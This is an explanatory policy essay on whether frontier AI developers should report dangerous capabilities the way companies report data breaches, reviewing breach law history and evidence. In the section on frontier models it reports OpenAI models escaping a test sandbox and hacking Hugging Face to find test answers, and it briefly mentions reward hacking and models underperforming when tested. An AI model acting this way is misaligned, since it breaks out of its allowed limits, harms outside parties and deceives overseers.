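# Should AI developers have to report dangerous capabilities, as companies report data breaches?

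## Breach notification and dangerous AI capabilities: the background

A breach notification law requires an organisation to tell the people affected, a public authority or both when personal data it holds leaks or reaches someone who shouldn't have it. California passed the first such law in the United States in 2002, and other states and the European Union followed. Since 2025, legislators in several places have passed or proposed laws that put a similar duty on developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. A developer would have to report when its model turns out to be capable of something very dangerous or acts against the developer's intentions. Whether such a duty makes sense depends partly on how closely a dangerous model resembles an exposed database.

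### How breach notification began

On 5 April 2002 a hacker broke into a payroll database at the Stephen P. Teale Data Center, which served the state of California. The computer held the Social Security numbers of 265,000 state employees, including Governor Gray Davis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyber Crime Fighters Escape Funding Cut*. The state controller's office discovered the break-in on 7 May but, IT World Canada reported, did not tell employees or the public until 24 May. A union of state safety workers blamed the controller. Her office replied that it had called in a high-tech crime task force the day it discovered the break-in, and that the task force had advised against notifying staff, according to a news story reposted by Information Security News. State senator Steve Peace planned a hearing into the delay.

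Peace also wrote the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), usually called SB 1386. The governor approved it that September, and it took effect on 1 July 2003. It covered state agencies and any business operating in California. According to the act's findings, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department had seen its identity theft cases more than double in a year, to 1,932 in 2000, and victims needed to know quickly so they could act in time to limit the damage. SB 1386 required agencies and businesses to tell people when data protection had failed, but did not require them to protect data better.

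Telling people about a data breach is useful because they can act to protect themselves. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 446 (Hurtado)* (2025), an analysis of a later amendment, lists changing passwords, watching accounts and placing a credit freeze as steps they can take. A credit freeze stops most lenders from seeing a person's credit file, which makes it hard for a thief to borrow in that person's name.

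For almost two years only Californians had a right to such notice, and the ChoicePoint case made this obvious to people in other states. ChoicePoint, a Georgia company, sold personal information, including credit histories, to more than 50,000 businesses. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, later alleged that it had accepted customers who lied about their credentials and gave commercial mail drops as business addresses. In October 2004 the company reported suspicious accounts to the Los Angeles sheriff. ChoicePoint said the lead investigator told it to hold off telling consumers until January, according to Claims Journal's *ChoicePoint Notifies 144,778 of Theft; Nigerian Perpetrator Sentenced to 16 Months* (2005). It then wrote to about 35,000 people, all in California.

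Another 110,000 people lived in other states. ChoicePoint said it wrote to them later because the investigation had not initially shown that they might be affected. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005), however, the company agreed to notify everyone only after attorneys general from 19 states pressed it. Joanne McNabb, who ran California's privacy office, said that without the state's law "they wouldn't necessarily have been telling anybody."

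Twenty-six states were considering breach notification proposals that year, and by October 2013 all but four had a law like California's, according to the California Board of Psychology (2013). ChoicePoint's notice also exposed conduct that the FTC could punish under laws unrelated to notification. The FTC brought a case over the company's screening of customers and its misleading privacy promises, and ChoicePoint paid $10 million in civil penalties and $5 million in redress to consumers.

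SB 1386 required notice to individuals but not to any regulator. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires both. Under Article 33, the organisation responsible for the data must notify a supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Under *Article 34 Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject*, it must notify individuals only if the breach is likely to create a "high risk" to those rights and freedoms. It doesn't have to notify them if encryption or a similar measure made the data unreadable, or if it has since removed the high risk. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, a public announcement is enough. The authority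 therefore learns of some breaches that the public does not, and it can order an organisation to tell the people affected if the organisation has underestimated the risk.

That gap may close, though the thresholds set in 2016 are still the law. Slaughter and May's *What changes does the Digital Omnibus make to the EU GDPR* explains that the European Commission has proposed raising the threshold for telling the authority to "high risk" as well, and allowing 96 hours to do so. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the European Parliament had not yet settled its own.

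### The five parts of a duty

Anyone drafting a notification duty has to decide five things: the trigger, the reporting clock, who receives the report, what it must contain, and how the duty is enforced. The trigger is the fact that, once known, creates the duty to report. The reporting clock is the time allowed for reporting, starting from the moment the law counts as discovery. The two founding texts differ on these points.

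| | SB 1386, as passed in 2002 | GDPR Article 33 | GDPR Article 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An unauthorised person has acquired unencrypted personal data, or the holder reasonably believes so | A breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | A breach likely to cause a high risk to people |
| Clock | "The most expedient time possible"; police can ask for delay | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible | "Without undue delay" |
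| Recipient | Affected California residents | Supervisory authority | Affected individuals |
| Contents | No list | Nature of the breach, approximate numbers, likely consequences, remedies, a contact | Much the same in plain language, without the numbers |
| Enforcement | Damages claims by injured customers; court injunctions | Records that the authority can check; fines under another article | The authority can order notice; fines under another article |

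A choice about one part of a notification law limits the choices about the others. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline leaves little time to understand a break-in, so the law lets organisations send their information in phases. California's SB 1386 set only a vague deadline and did not specify what a notice must contain, but the state has since tightened both rules. A notice must now be titled "Notice of Data Breach" and include specified information. According to Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements*, a 30-day deadline has applied since January 2026, with two exceptions.

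For AI, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) divides the design of a reporting system somewhat differently, into the events, the information, the recipients and also those who must or may report. That last item hardly matters in breach law, since the holder of the data is the obvious one to report. With AI, the developer knows most about the model, but users and outside researchers often see things the developer has not.

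### Frontier models, dangerous capabilities and alignment failures

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, able to write software, analyse documents and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is one example. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has the weights can run a copy. Several laws define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. Bommasani and colleagues cite thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in an executive order of President Biden, since rescinded, and 10<sup>25</sup> in the EU's AI Act. They regard such thresholds as imperfect but necessary, because risk rises gradually but the law has to draw the line at a particular point.

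A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm if used, whether or not anyone has used it. The usual example is expert help with a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, records that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The developers had not shown that the capability existed, so a law that applied when a developer "discovers a dangerous capability" would leave them unsure whether they had discovered one.

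An alignment failure occurs when a model acts against what its developer or user intended. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the clearest example so far, which became public in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined them to an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, partly with stolen credentials. According to OpenAI, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

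Hugging Face detected the intrusion, which involved more than 17,000 automated actions, and shut it down days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to attack another company. The episode was both an incident, meaning an event that has happened, and evidence of a capability, since the models had shown what they could do against real defences. KQED pointed out that no law in force required AI companies to disclose such events to the public the way California requires hacked companies to disclose a breach.

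### Why a capability may surface only after release

OpenAI was looking for hacking skill when it found some, but developers often learn what a model can do only after other people have access to it. No document lists a model's abilities, so testers have to discover them by setting tasks, and a model can do poorly on a clumsily worded task but well on a better one. After release, a great many people try different wordings, and some find prompts that work better than any the developer tried or that get past the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A test that counted refusals as evidence of safety would therefore miss any capability the safeguards were hiding.

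The model can also gain abilities without any change to its weights, when people connect it to search engines, laboratory software or other programs, or let it use more computing power on each answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to techniques applied after initial training and to extra computing power during use. Developers try to allow for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to test with the tools "in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use, and asks for more detail on how the company does so. Pre-release tests cannot include tools that appear after the model's release.

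Others fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a short time on chosen examples. This can add knowledge or change behaviour in ways the original tests never covered. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. These were faults of behaviour rather than new skills, but anyone relying on the test scores would have missed them.

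Outside researchers find risks in AI models because they outnumber developers' own testers. Bommasani and colleagues argue that thousands of people are willing to probe these models, far more than any company's staff and contractors, and that they bring different expertise and have no commercial stake in what they find. Many developers' terms of service forbid this kind of research, so some risks that outsiders could find go undiscovered or unreported.

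With better testing, developers would make some of these discoveries earlier. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes running a new model on realistic user requests before launch and auditing its answers. This method would have caught "calculator hacking" in OpenAI's GPT-5.1 before release. Calculator hacking was a new form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get the reward in training without doing the task as intended. This result concerns misbehaviour in ordinary use. The method is less suited to finding rare expert misuse, which a sample of everyday requests would seldom include. Models are also getting better at telling tests from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed when tested.

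If a developer discovers a dangerous capability after release, its options depend on who holds the model's weights. A company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access can watch for misuse, add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which helps research, including safety research, but they cannot recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says such models spread "quickly and irreversibly", beyond central monitoring, and notes that users have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the spread is international, so an order from one government would not reach most copies. A report filed after such a release can still warn those who might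 have to defend themselves, but it cannot take the model out of circulation.

### An event and a property

A data breach happens on a particular date and affects identifiable people. Under the GDPR, companies report the approximate number of people affected, and SB 1386 requires companies to notify them. Most may not be harmed. The FTC said the ChoicePoint breach affected more than 163,000 people and led to at least 800 cases of identity theft, or about one known case for every 200 people. But each of those people faced a definite risk and could freeze their credit file.

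A dangerous capability is a standing property of a model that exists before anyone notices it and may never harm anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a model that passes a test of some dangerous skill may seldom try to use that skill outside the test, or may often fail when it does. It adds that gaps in testing do not prove that a hidden capability exists. Existing reporting systems in medicine and transport offer only partial help because they mostly start from something that went wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face would fit such a system, since it had a date and a victim, but a test result suggesting that a model could guide a novice towards a weapon would not. The developer holding that result has no list of customers to notify, and anyone could be at risk.

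## What breach notification laws achieved

Breach notification laws probably reduced identity theft in the United States by a few percent, and they made some companies slightly more careful with their data. It is less clear how. A notice could work in four ways. People who receive one can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit. Customers and investors can punish the company, which gives other companies a reason to guard their data. A regulator can investigate and order changes. Other companies can learn how the attackers got in and close the same gap in their own systems.

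People who are notified of a breach can protect themselves, which limits the harm from that breach but doesn't make anyone's data safer. Damage to reputation, action by regulators and learning across firms work mostly by preventing later breaches. Most researchers have measured either identity theft or security, and a good result for one doesn't guarantee a good result for the other.

### The estimated fall in identity theft

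Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that breach notification laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1 percent. A working-paper version, which sets out the method in full, gives a figure of 5.7 percent. Both estimates use victims' complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009.

States adopted their laws at different times, which gave the researchers something close to an experiment. The states without a law gave some idea of what would have happened in the others had they not passed one. California had the only law until 2005. Eight states joined it that year and 19 more in 2006, and by the end of 2009 only five had no law.

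*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) illustrates the idea with two states, only one of which had adopted a law. The figures are reports of identity theft per 100,000 people.

| | 2006 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado (law) | 92.5 | 89 | −3.5 |
| New Mexico (no law) | 83 | 87.5 | +4.5 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −8 |

Colorado's rate fell by 3.5 reports per 100,000 people while New Mexico's rose by 4.5. Without the law, Colorado's might have risen by 4.5 too, so the estimated effect is 8 fewer reports per 100,000. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. With only two states, that is a big assumption, because the estimate also includes the effect of anything else that changed in Colorado that year.

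Romanosky and colleagues applied the same logic to all 50 states at once:

1. They counted the complaints from each state in each half-year, which gave 800 observations (50 states over 16 half-years).
2. They marked whether the state had a law in force at the time.
3. They removed each state's usual level of identity theft, and also the rise or fall common to all states in each half-year. A state with permanently high rates, or a bad year for the whole country, therefore could not pass for an effect of the law.
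4. They adjusted for income, unemployment, population, complaints about other kinds of fraud, and two other legal changes: credit freeze laws and the right to a free annual credit report.

For state *s* in half-year *t*, the equation is:

log(reports<sub>st</sub>) = β × law<sub>st</sub> + controls<sub>st</sub> + state<sub>s</sub> + period<sub>t</sub> + error<sub>st</sub>

Here "law" is 1 if the state had a law and 0 if it did not, and β is the effect of having one. Because the equation uses logarithms, the estimate of β, −0.057, means roughly 5.7 percent fewer reports.

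Americans filed an average of 238,791 reports a year over the period, so a 5.7 percent reduction is about 13,600 fewer reports a year. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 9.8 percent, or about 4,100 to 23,400 reports. The published figure of 6.1 percent would mean about 14,600. Romanosky and colleagues valued the reduction at $87 million a year, using an average theft of $6,383. But victims lost only $422 on average, since businesses and banks bore most of the cost, so the direct saving to victims was closer to $6 million a year.

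Another problem is that the paper presents the percentage as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but the FTC complaints cover identity theft of every kind, including cases that began with a stolen wallet. If the laws had no effect on those other cases, the estimated number of cases prevented is still sound, but the percentage is too low for theft caused by breaches, which is only part of the total. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study of US Secret Service cases in which 26.5 percent of those with a known source originated from companies. At that share, about 63,000 of the yearly reports came from companies' data, and 13,600 fewer would mean that the laws prevented roughly a fifth of them. That is a surprisingly large effect for a letter that many recipients ignore, so companies may also have improved their security, or the estimate may be too high.

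### Reasons for caution

In a blog post reproduced in *Recommended* (Dissent, 2010), Romanosky said an initial analysis of 2002 to 2006 had found no statistically significant effect. The team found one after adding three more years of data. Romanosky thought that companies had needed time to adapt and that more consumers might have begun to act. This explanation is reasonable, but the effect doesn't seem to have grown with time. In the working paper, reports were about 3 percent lower a year after a law took effect, while the changes at six and 18 months were too small to distinguish from chance.

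The estimate also depends on the measure used. When Romanosky and colleagues used reports per 100,000 people instead of logarithms, the reduction was 4.1 percent and significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that if the laws had no effect, a result that strong would occur by chance up to one time in ten. They preferred the logarithmic version because it fitted the data better. They also dropped each state and several of the years in turn, and found that no single one accounted for the result.

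Complaints are an imperfect measure of crime because many victims never complain. This wouldn't bias the results if the share who complain stayed constant, but a new law might raise that share by making people more aware of identity theft. The law would then look less effective than it was. Romanosky and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting mentions of "identity theft" in two newspapers in each state, and their result held. Kesari identifies another weakness in the FTC's data. Attorneys general and consumer agencies from only 25 states contribute to it directly, so those states probably appear to have more identity theft than they do.

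Comparing states that passed laws at different times can give misleading results. If states passed laws after an unusually bad year, rates might have fallen afterwards anyway. Romanosky and colleagues checked for this and found that states with more identity theft did not pass laws sooner or faster than others. Effects that cross state lines are harder to rule out. A national company that improves its security because of California's law also protects its customers in Ohio, so comparing the two states will underestimate the law's effect.

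The standard method also has a more technical problem, which came to light later. It compares states that adopt a law late with states that adopted one earlier, as well as with states that have no law. If identity theft is still falling in an early state because of its own law, the comparison will make a late state's law look less effective than it is. Economists have since developed methods that avoid such comparisons.

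### Later studies

Kesari applied one of these newer methods to data from 2000 to 2020. The method compares each state that adopted a law with a "synthetic" version of that state, a weighted mix of states without the law whose identity theft rates had closely tracked that state's before adoption. The gap between the two after adoption is the estimated effect. The estimated average effect of a basic duty to notify the people affected was a 5.55 percent fall in identity theft reports, very close to the older estimate. In a country of 330 million people, that is about 14,900 fewer reports.

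Kesari's main interest, however, was in what individual provisions add.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports | Change per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify individuals | −5.55% | −4.50 |
| Notice to the attorney general or a similar regulator | −9.58% | −10.67 |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.71% | −10.43 |
| Fixed time limit for notice | −9.32% | −7.88 |
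| Individuals' right to sue | −3.40% | −3.66 |
| Notice required if encrypted data is stolen with its key | −11.46% | −15.65 |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.91% | +5.15 |

The table is not a reliable guide to how much each provision would achieve in a new law. The effects cannot be added together, and the summary results come without margins of error. Each effect is an average over states that sometimes moved in opposite directions. If a state introduced a time limit and notice to its attorney general together, it would be hard to tell which one caused any change. The figure for time limits looks especially weak because, before adoption, the average of the synthetic states matched the average of the real ones much less closely than for any other provision. Kesari had to leave out California's 2003 law, the first of its kind, because there were too few earlier years to build a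 comparison.

Most states let a company skip the notice if it investigates and concludes that harm is unlikely. The last row shows that identity theft reports rose in states without this exemption. This is the table's most surprising result, because one would expect companies to abuse the exemption. Kesari doubts that the extra notices caused identity theft, and thinks it more likely that companies had to investigate breaches properly to use the exemption, or invested in security in the hope of qualifying for it. People who received more notices may also have reported more crimes, although Kesari found little evidence of that.

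A 2016 study by Sullivan and Maniff, which Kesari discusses, reached the opposite conclusion on exemptions for low-risk breaches, encryption rules and time limits. It used an ordinary regression and data only up to 2015. Both studies found less identity theft where companies had to notify regulators and credit reporting agencies, and where individuals could sue, so those three findings deserve more confidence than the rest of the table.

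In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Greenwood and Vaaler (2023) found that the laws reduced neither the number nor the size of breaches, nor the later misuse of data. They describe these as precise estimates of no effect, meaning that their data would have revealed any effect that wasn't small. According to Kesari, they also found no effect on identity theft reports. Their method is similar to that of Romanosky and colleagues, so newer statistics alone don't explain why the two studies disagree. Greenwood and Vaaler suggest that the laws failed because standards were inconsistent and the public was poorly informed, and they favour a single federal law.

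The evidence on medical identity theft comes from one state. Kesari (2022), in *Do data breach notification laws reduce medical identity theft?*, studied California's stricter notice standards of 2016, using complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency. California had 3.5 fewer reports per 100,000 people than a synthetic control built from other states, or about 1,400 fewer in a state of 39 million. The study tested a change to an existing law, not the introduction of a new one. Legislators were also tightening California's rules on encrypted data at about that time, so clearer notices may not explain the whole difference.

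Together, these studies make a fall of around 5 percent more likely than no fall, but Greenwood and Vaaler's result is strong enough that zero can't be ruled out.

### What people do with a notice

Many people do not act to protect themselves after being notified of a breach. After the ChoicePoint breach, fewer than 10 percent of the 163,000 people notified took up the free credit monitoring, according to figures that Romanosky and colleagues collected. They also cite an FTC survey in which 44 percent of identity theft victims had ignored breach notification letters. In a survey by the research firm Ponemon, 77 percent of respondents were worried about losing personal information, but only 47 percent had used free or subsidised monitoring. Kesari puts the share of people who accept a credit freeze or identity theft protection when a company offers it at 9 to 30 percent. These figures cover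 different people and different offers, so they cannot be meaningfully averaged, but none shows a majority accepting the help offered.

Romanosky and colleagues attribute this to optimism, inertia, and a belief that precautions are not worth taking. That belief may be correct. *An Economic Analysis of Notification Requirements for Data Security Breaches* estimated that perhaps 2 percent of the people exposed in a breach become victims of fraud, mostly through charges on existing accounts, for which they have little liability. It forecast that even a well-designed notification programme would remove only 10 to 20 percent of the expected costs. This sceptical forecast is not far from the favourable estimate of Romanosky and colleagues, if their result means that the laws prevented about a fifth of breach-related cases. The comparison is loose, because one figure measures costs and the other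 cases. But much of the argument has been about whether an effect of that size justifies the trouble of notification, rather than about the size itself.

Acting quickly seems to help those who do act. Romanosky and colleagues cite research by the consultancy Javelin, which found losses 21 percent lower when people detected identity theft within the first week. Some of that difference may arise because simple frauds cause smaller losses and are easier to spot.

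Notices are now so common that people may have stopped paying attention to them. The *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026), from the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US nonprofit that helps victims, includes a survey of 1,040 consumers. Eighty percent had received a notice in the past year, and nearly 40 percent had received between three and five. Romanosky and colleagues had suggested years earlier that people might act on the first few notices and ignore the rest, which would explain why the benefit they measured seemed to fade, but this is still a conjecture. In the Center's survey, 88 percent of people who had received a notice reported some bad consequence, most often more spam or robocalls, but there was no comparison group, and people who receive no notices get spam too.

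Even if everyone acted on every notice, notices could prevent only some identity compromises. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The 2026 ITRC Trends in Identity Report* (2026) attributes 10 percent of the compromises in 2025–26 to breaches, down from 14 percent a year earlier. Scams in which victims handed over their own information made up 36 percent, and access to a phone or computer 27 percent. People who contact the centre are not representative of all victims, and victims often don't know where a thief got their data. Still, the figures suggest that notices can now help with a smaller share of identity compromises than in the 2000s.

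The evidence for self-protection is therefore moderate at best. A minority of people take useful steps, and some of them presumably avoid a loss, but no study here followed individuals to see whether those who acted suffered less fraud than similar people who did not. Kesari proposes enrolling people in protection automatically and letting them opt out.

### Reputation

Legislators expected customers to desert a company that lost their data. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested this directly at a large retailer. Contrary to the legislators' expectation, it found no loss of revenue at 302 stores around the time the company disclosed a major breach. The study covers only one retailer, and shoppers whose bank will refund a stolen payment have less reason to leave than patients of a clinic that has leaked their records.

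Investors react to breach disclosures, but not for long. Romanosky and colleagues describe a study in which share prices fell by 0.6 percent on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach and soon recovered. In another study, breached companies' sales rose relative to other companies' over the following year. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach it disclosed in 2007, but a year later its quarterly profits were up 47 percent. ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees, and LexisNexis's parent company then set out to buy it.

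The evidence that breach notices do lasting damage to a company's reputation is weak. Managers might still fear such damage and spend money to avoid it, and the evidence on whether they did is somewhat more encouraging.

### Companies' security

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment*, observed companies' security from outside by checking which version of web server software they ran. This software delivers a company's website, and its makers regularly release updates to fix security flaws. Most servers reveal their version number to visitors, and the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of websites, records it. Murciano-Goroff collected these records for 213,810 US companies.

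Murciano-Goroff measured the effect of California's SB 1386 by comparing companies based in California with companies elsewhere, up to 2005. The comparison included only businesses with local customers, such as restaurants, florists and nursing homes, and excluded the states bordering California. A florist in Ohio has hardly any Californian customers, so the law gave it little reason to change. This design handles effects that cross state lines better than most of the identity theft studies do.

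Californian companies using Apache, then the most popular server software, ran versions about a third of a month newer than they would have without the law. The average version was 19 months old, so this was an improvement of 1.7 percent, or 2.7 percent if all the companies that hid their version number were up to date. Companies with more than 250 employees improved by roughly 7 to 8 percent. Murciano-Goroff detected no change among users of Microsoft's server, but the records for that server list only major versions and do not show smaller updates.

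Ten days is a small improvement. Murciano-Goroff also found that companies with older software were more likely to be hacked, and that doubling the software's age was associated with about 12 percent higher odds. By that relationship, an improvement of 1.7 percent would lower the odds by about 0.3 percent, and the larger improvement at big companies would lower them by a little over 1 percent. Changes on this scale could not explain a 6 percent fall in identity theft, though server updates are only one part of security and companies may have made other improvements that outsiders could not see.

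Companies seem to have responded more strongly where the law rewarded a specific measure, which made clear what they had to do. Miller and Tucker (2011), as summarised by Murciano-Goroff, found that companies encrypted more of their data in states that exempted them from giving notice when the lost data was encrypted. In line with this, Kesari found that identity theft reports fell by more than 11 percent in states that withdrew this exemption when the encryption key was stolen too. California's legislators had expected their encryption rules to work by encouraging encryption rather than by producing more notices.

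Financial researchers have looked for the same response in company accounts and share prices. Ashraf and Sunder, in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, found that investors on average demanded a lower return for holding a company's shares after states passed the laws. The drop was smaller at companies that had already taken steps against cyber risk. Companies also became more likely to invest more in cybersecurity. This fits the idea that the laws pushed careless companies to improve.

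*Data breaches and corporate liquidity management*, however, reports that companies held more cash after the laws, and interprets this as a sign that disclosure had made breaches riskier for them. A company might sensibly spend more to prevent a breach and also save more in case one happens, but the two papers still disagree about whether shareholders ended up bearing more risk or less. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* may help explain the disagreement, because it shows that companies responded differently. Investment rose at companies in states with stricter laws and at those with a higher risk of a breach. Where companies did not invest more, their risk grew, and insiders made larger profits by selling shares.

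Studies disagree about whether breach notification laws reduced the number of breaches. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* reports a significant fall after the laws, especially at companies that relied on sensitive customer data. Companies subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. Greenwood and Vaaler, as described above, found no fall.

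Neither count is a reliable measure of security. Before the laws, companies could keep breaches secret, so the number of known breaches should rise once they have to disclose them, even if the true number is falling. Romanosky and colleagues decided against counting breaches for this reason. The bias could hide a real improvement in Greenwood and Vaaler's data. A recorded fall is stronger evidence of improvement, unless companies responded to the law by concealing more breaches. The evidence fairly consistently suggests that security improved, but where researchers could measure the size of the improvement directly, it was small.

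### Action by regulators

The case for making companies notify a regulator is stronger than the case for relying on reputation. In Kesari's study, identity theft reports fell by 9.58 percent after states required notice to the attorney general or a similar authority. Sullivan and Maniff had also found a reduction. Giving individuals the right to sue had a much smaller effect, which isn't surprising because courts tend to reject breach claims when the damage is hard to calculate.

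Investigations and fines may not have caused the reduction. Kesari's method cannot separate the possible mechanisms, and he groups notice to regulators with the measures that help consumers protect themselves. Notice to credit reporting agencies had a broadly similar effect, and these agencies can freeze a credit file but can't fine anyone. The benefit may therefore come from telling an organisation that has more expertise and resources than the average consumer, whatever its powers. Alternatively, states that require notice to the attorney general may simply have more active attorneys general, who would have pursued careless companies even without the requirement.

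ChoicePoint's penalties for poor screening of customers show that a regulator can use a breach notice to address the cause of the breach, which a person can't do by freezing their credit file. One case doesn't show how often notices lead to enforcement.

### Learning across firms

The effect of notices on other companies is the least studied of the four. None of the studies above tests whether companies fix a weakness after reading about a breach it caused elsewhere. Murciano-Goroff's data do show that many companies, in California and elsewhere, updated their servers after an unexpected announcement of a security flaw in Apache in July 2002. The change was so large that Murciano-Goroff began the analysis of the California law after it, to avoid confusing the two effects. The announcement was not a breach notice, but the response suggests that companies will act quickly on a warning if it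 identifies the problem and a remedy exists.

Breach notices have become less informative about how attacks happen. The Identity Theft Resource Center found that in 2020 nearly every organisation that suffered a breach clearly explained how it happened. By 2023, 45 percent of notices contained no information about the attack, and the share rose to 65 percent in 2024 and 70 percent in 2025. The centre's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) reports that only 24 percent of notices in the first half of 2026 gave any details of the method, the lowest rate it has recorded. The centre's president, James E. Lee, blamed state laws that "simply do not work".

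A second count shows the same trend, though less dramatically. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit, tracks breaches through filings that government agencies publish. According to its *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026), it could not determine the cause of 33.8 percent of breaches in the first half of 2026, up from 22.6 percent in 2022. Its figure is probably lower than the first count's because it needs only enough information to assign a broad category, such as hacking. Part of the increase occurred because more agencies now publish a summary table without the company's letter. But even among breaches with a public letter, the share without an identifiable cause has more than doubled since 2022.

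The public record can be least complete for the largest breaches. In April 2026 attackers broke into Canvas, a learning platform used by more than 8,000 institutions, according to its owner, Instructure. The attackers claimed to have data on 275 million people. The clearinghouse found only 15 public filings about the breach, from four states, which together confirmed about 18,400 people affected. Each organisation had reported what its own state required, and no filing described the whole event.

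Romanosky and colleagues cite a 2007 study that found very few notification letters told people what data the company had lost or whom to contact for help. California has since specified what a notice must contain, and Kesari's result on medical identity theft is some evidence that such rules help consumers. Other companies, however, can learn from a breach only if they can see the report. According to the clearinghouse, 36 states require companies to report breaches to the attorney general or another agency, but only 21 make those reports public.

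## Whether the case for breach notification carries over to AI

Only part of the reasoning behind breach notification applies to AI. Most people can do nothing if they learn that a model can help design a weapon, but an authority, a software maker or a rival developer often can. The argument for a duty to report therefore depends mainly on these groups' ability to act, and on outsiders having no reliable way to learn what a developer's own tests have found.

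### How the four mechanisms apply

A person whose Social Security number has leaked can freeze their credit file. People have no comparable protection against a stranger with an engineered virus, so telling the public that a model could help make one would mostly cause worry. The developer's customers are a partial exception, because a company that lets a model read its email and run programs can withdraw those permissions if it learns that the model has deceived other users.

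Organisations have more options, especially against hacking. When a model is good at finding software flaws, software makers can look for the same flaws and fix them before attackers exploit them. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, describes a pilot scheme in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems. By the agency's count, the warnings led organisations to fix or contain over 3 million vulnerabilities. Some would have acted anyway, but technical staff can use a warning that would be useless to most consumers. There are fewer remedies for biological risks. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders more strictly, but a vaccine takes far longer to produce than a software patch.

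Damage to reputation was a weak deterrent for companies that lost data, and it may be weaker still for AI developers. Unlike a report of a breach, a public report of a dangerous capability could even work as an advertisement, because skill at hacking is closely related to skill at programming, which customers pay for. Gailmard and colleagues note that some companies already exaggerate their AI's abilities to investors, consumers and regulators. A report that a model had deceived its users would be more embarrassing, so reputation may do more to discourage alignment failures.

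The argument that notification lets an authority act carries over best to AI, and events in 2026 showed how drastic that action can be. In April Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. On 12 June the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and another model, Fable, which forced Anthropic to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A government that knows about a capability can evidently act on it without a new AI law. The episode also gives other developers a reason not to disclose dangerous capabilities.

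Most authorities are less well equipped to check what companies tell them. Gailmard and colleagues point out that the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main centre for testing AI, had a budget of $10 million for 2024. Amazon alone had invested $4 billion in Anthropic.

AI developers could learn more from each other's reports than companies learn from breach notices, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and they use similar methods. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards will often work on another's. But companies now rarely explain in breach notices how the attackers got in, and an AI report would help rivals only if it included that kind of technical detail. Rivals would also learn from the report what is possible, which the developer may regard as a commercial secret.

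### The case for a duty

Developers know things about their models that nobody else can find out. Gailmard and colleagues observe that when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned publicly in 2023 about the biological risks of advanced AI, the evidence came from internal studies that the company had not published. Companies' filings with the US financial regulator seldom provide such information, because they describe AI risks with little technical detail. Bommasani and colleagues found that the industry has no settled norms for openness and remains opaque in important areas.

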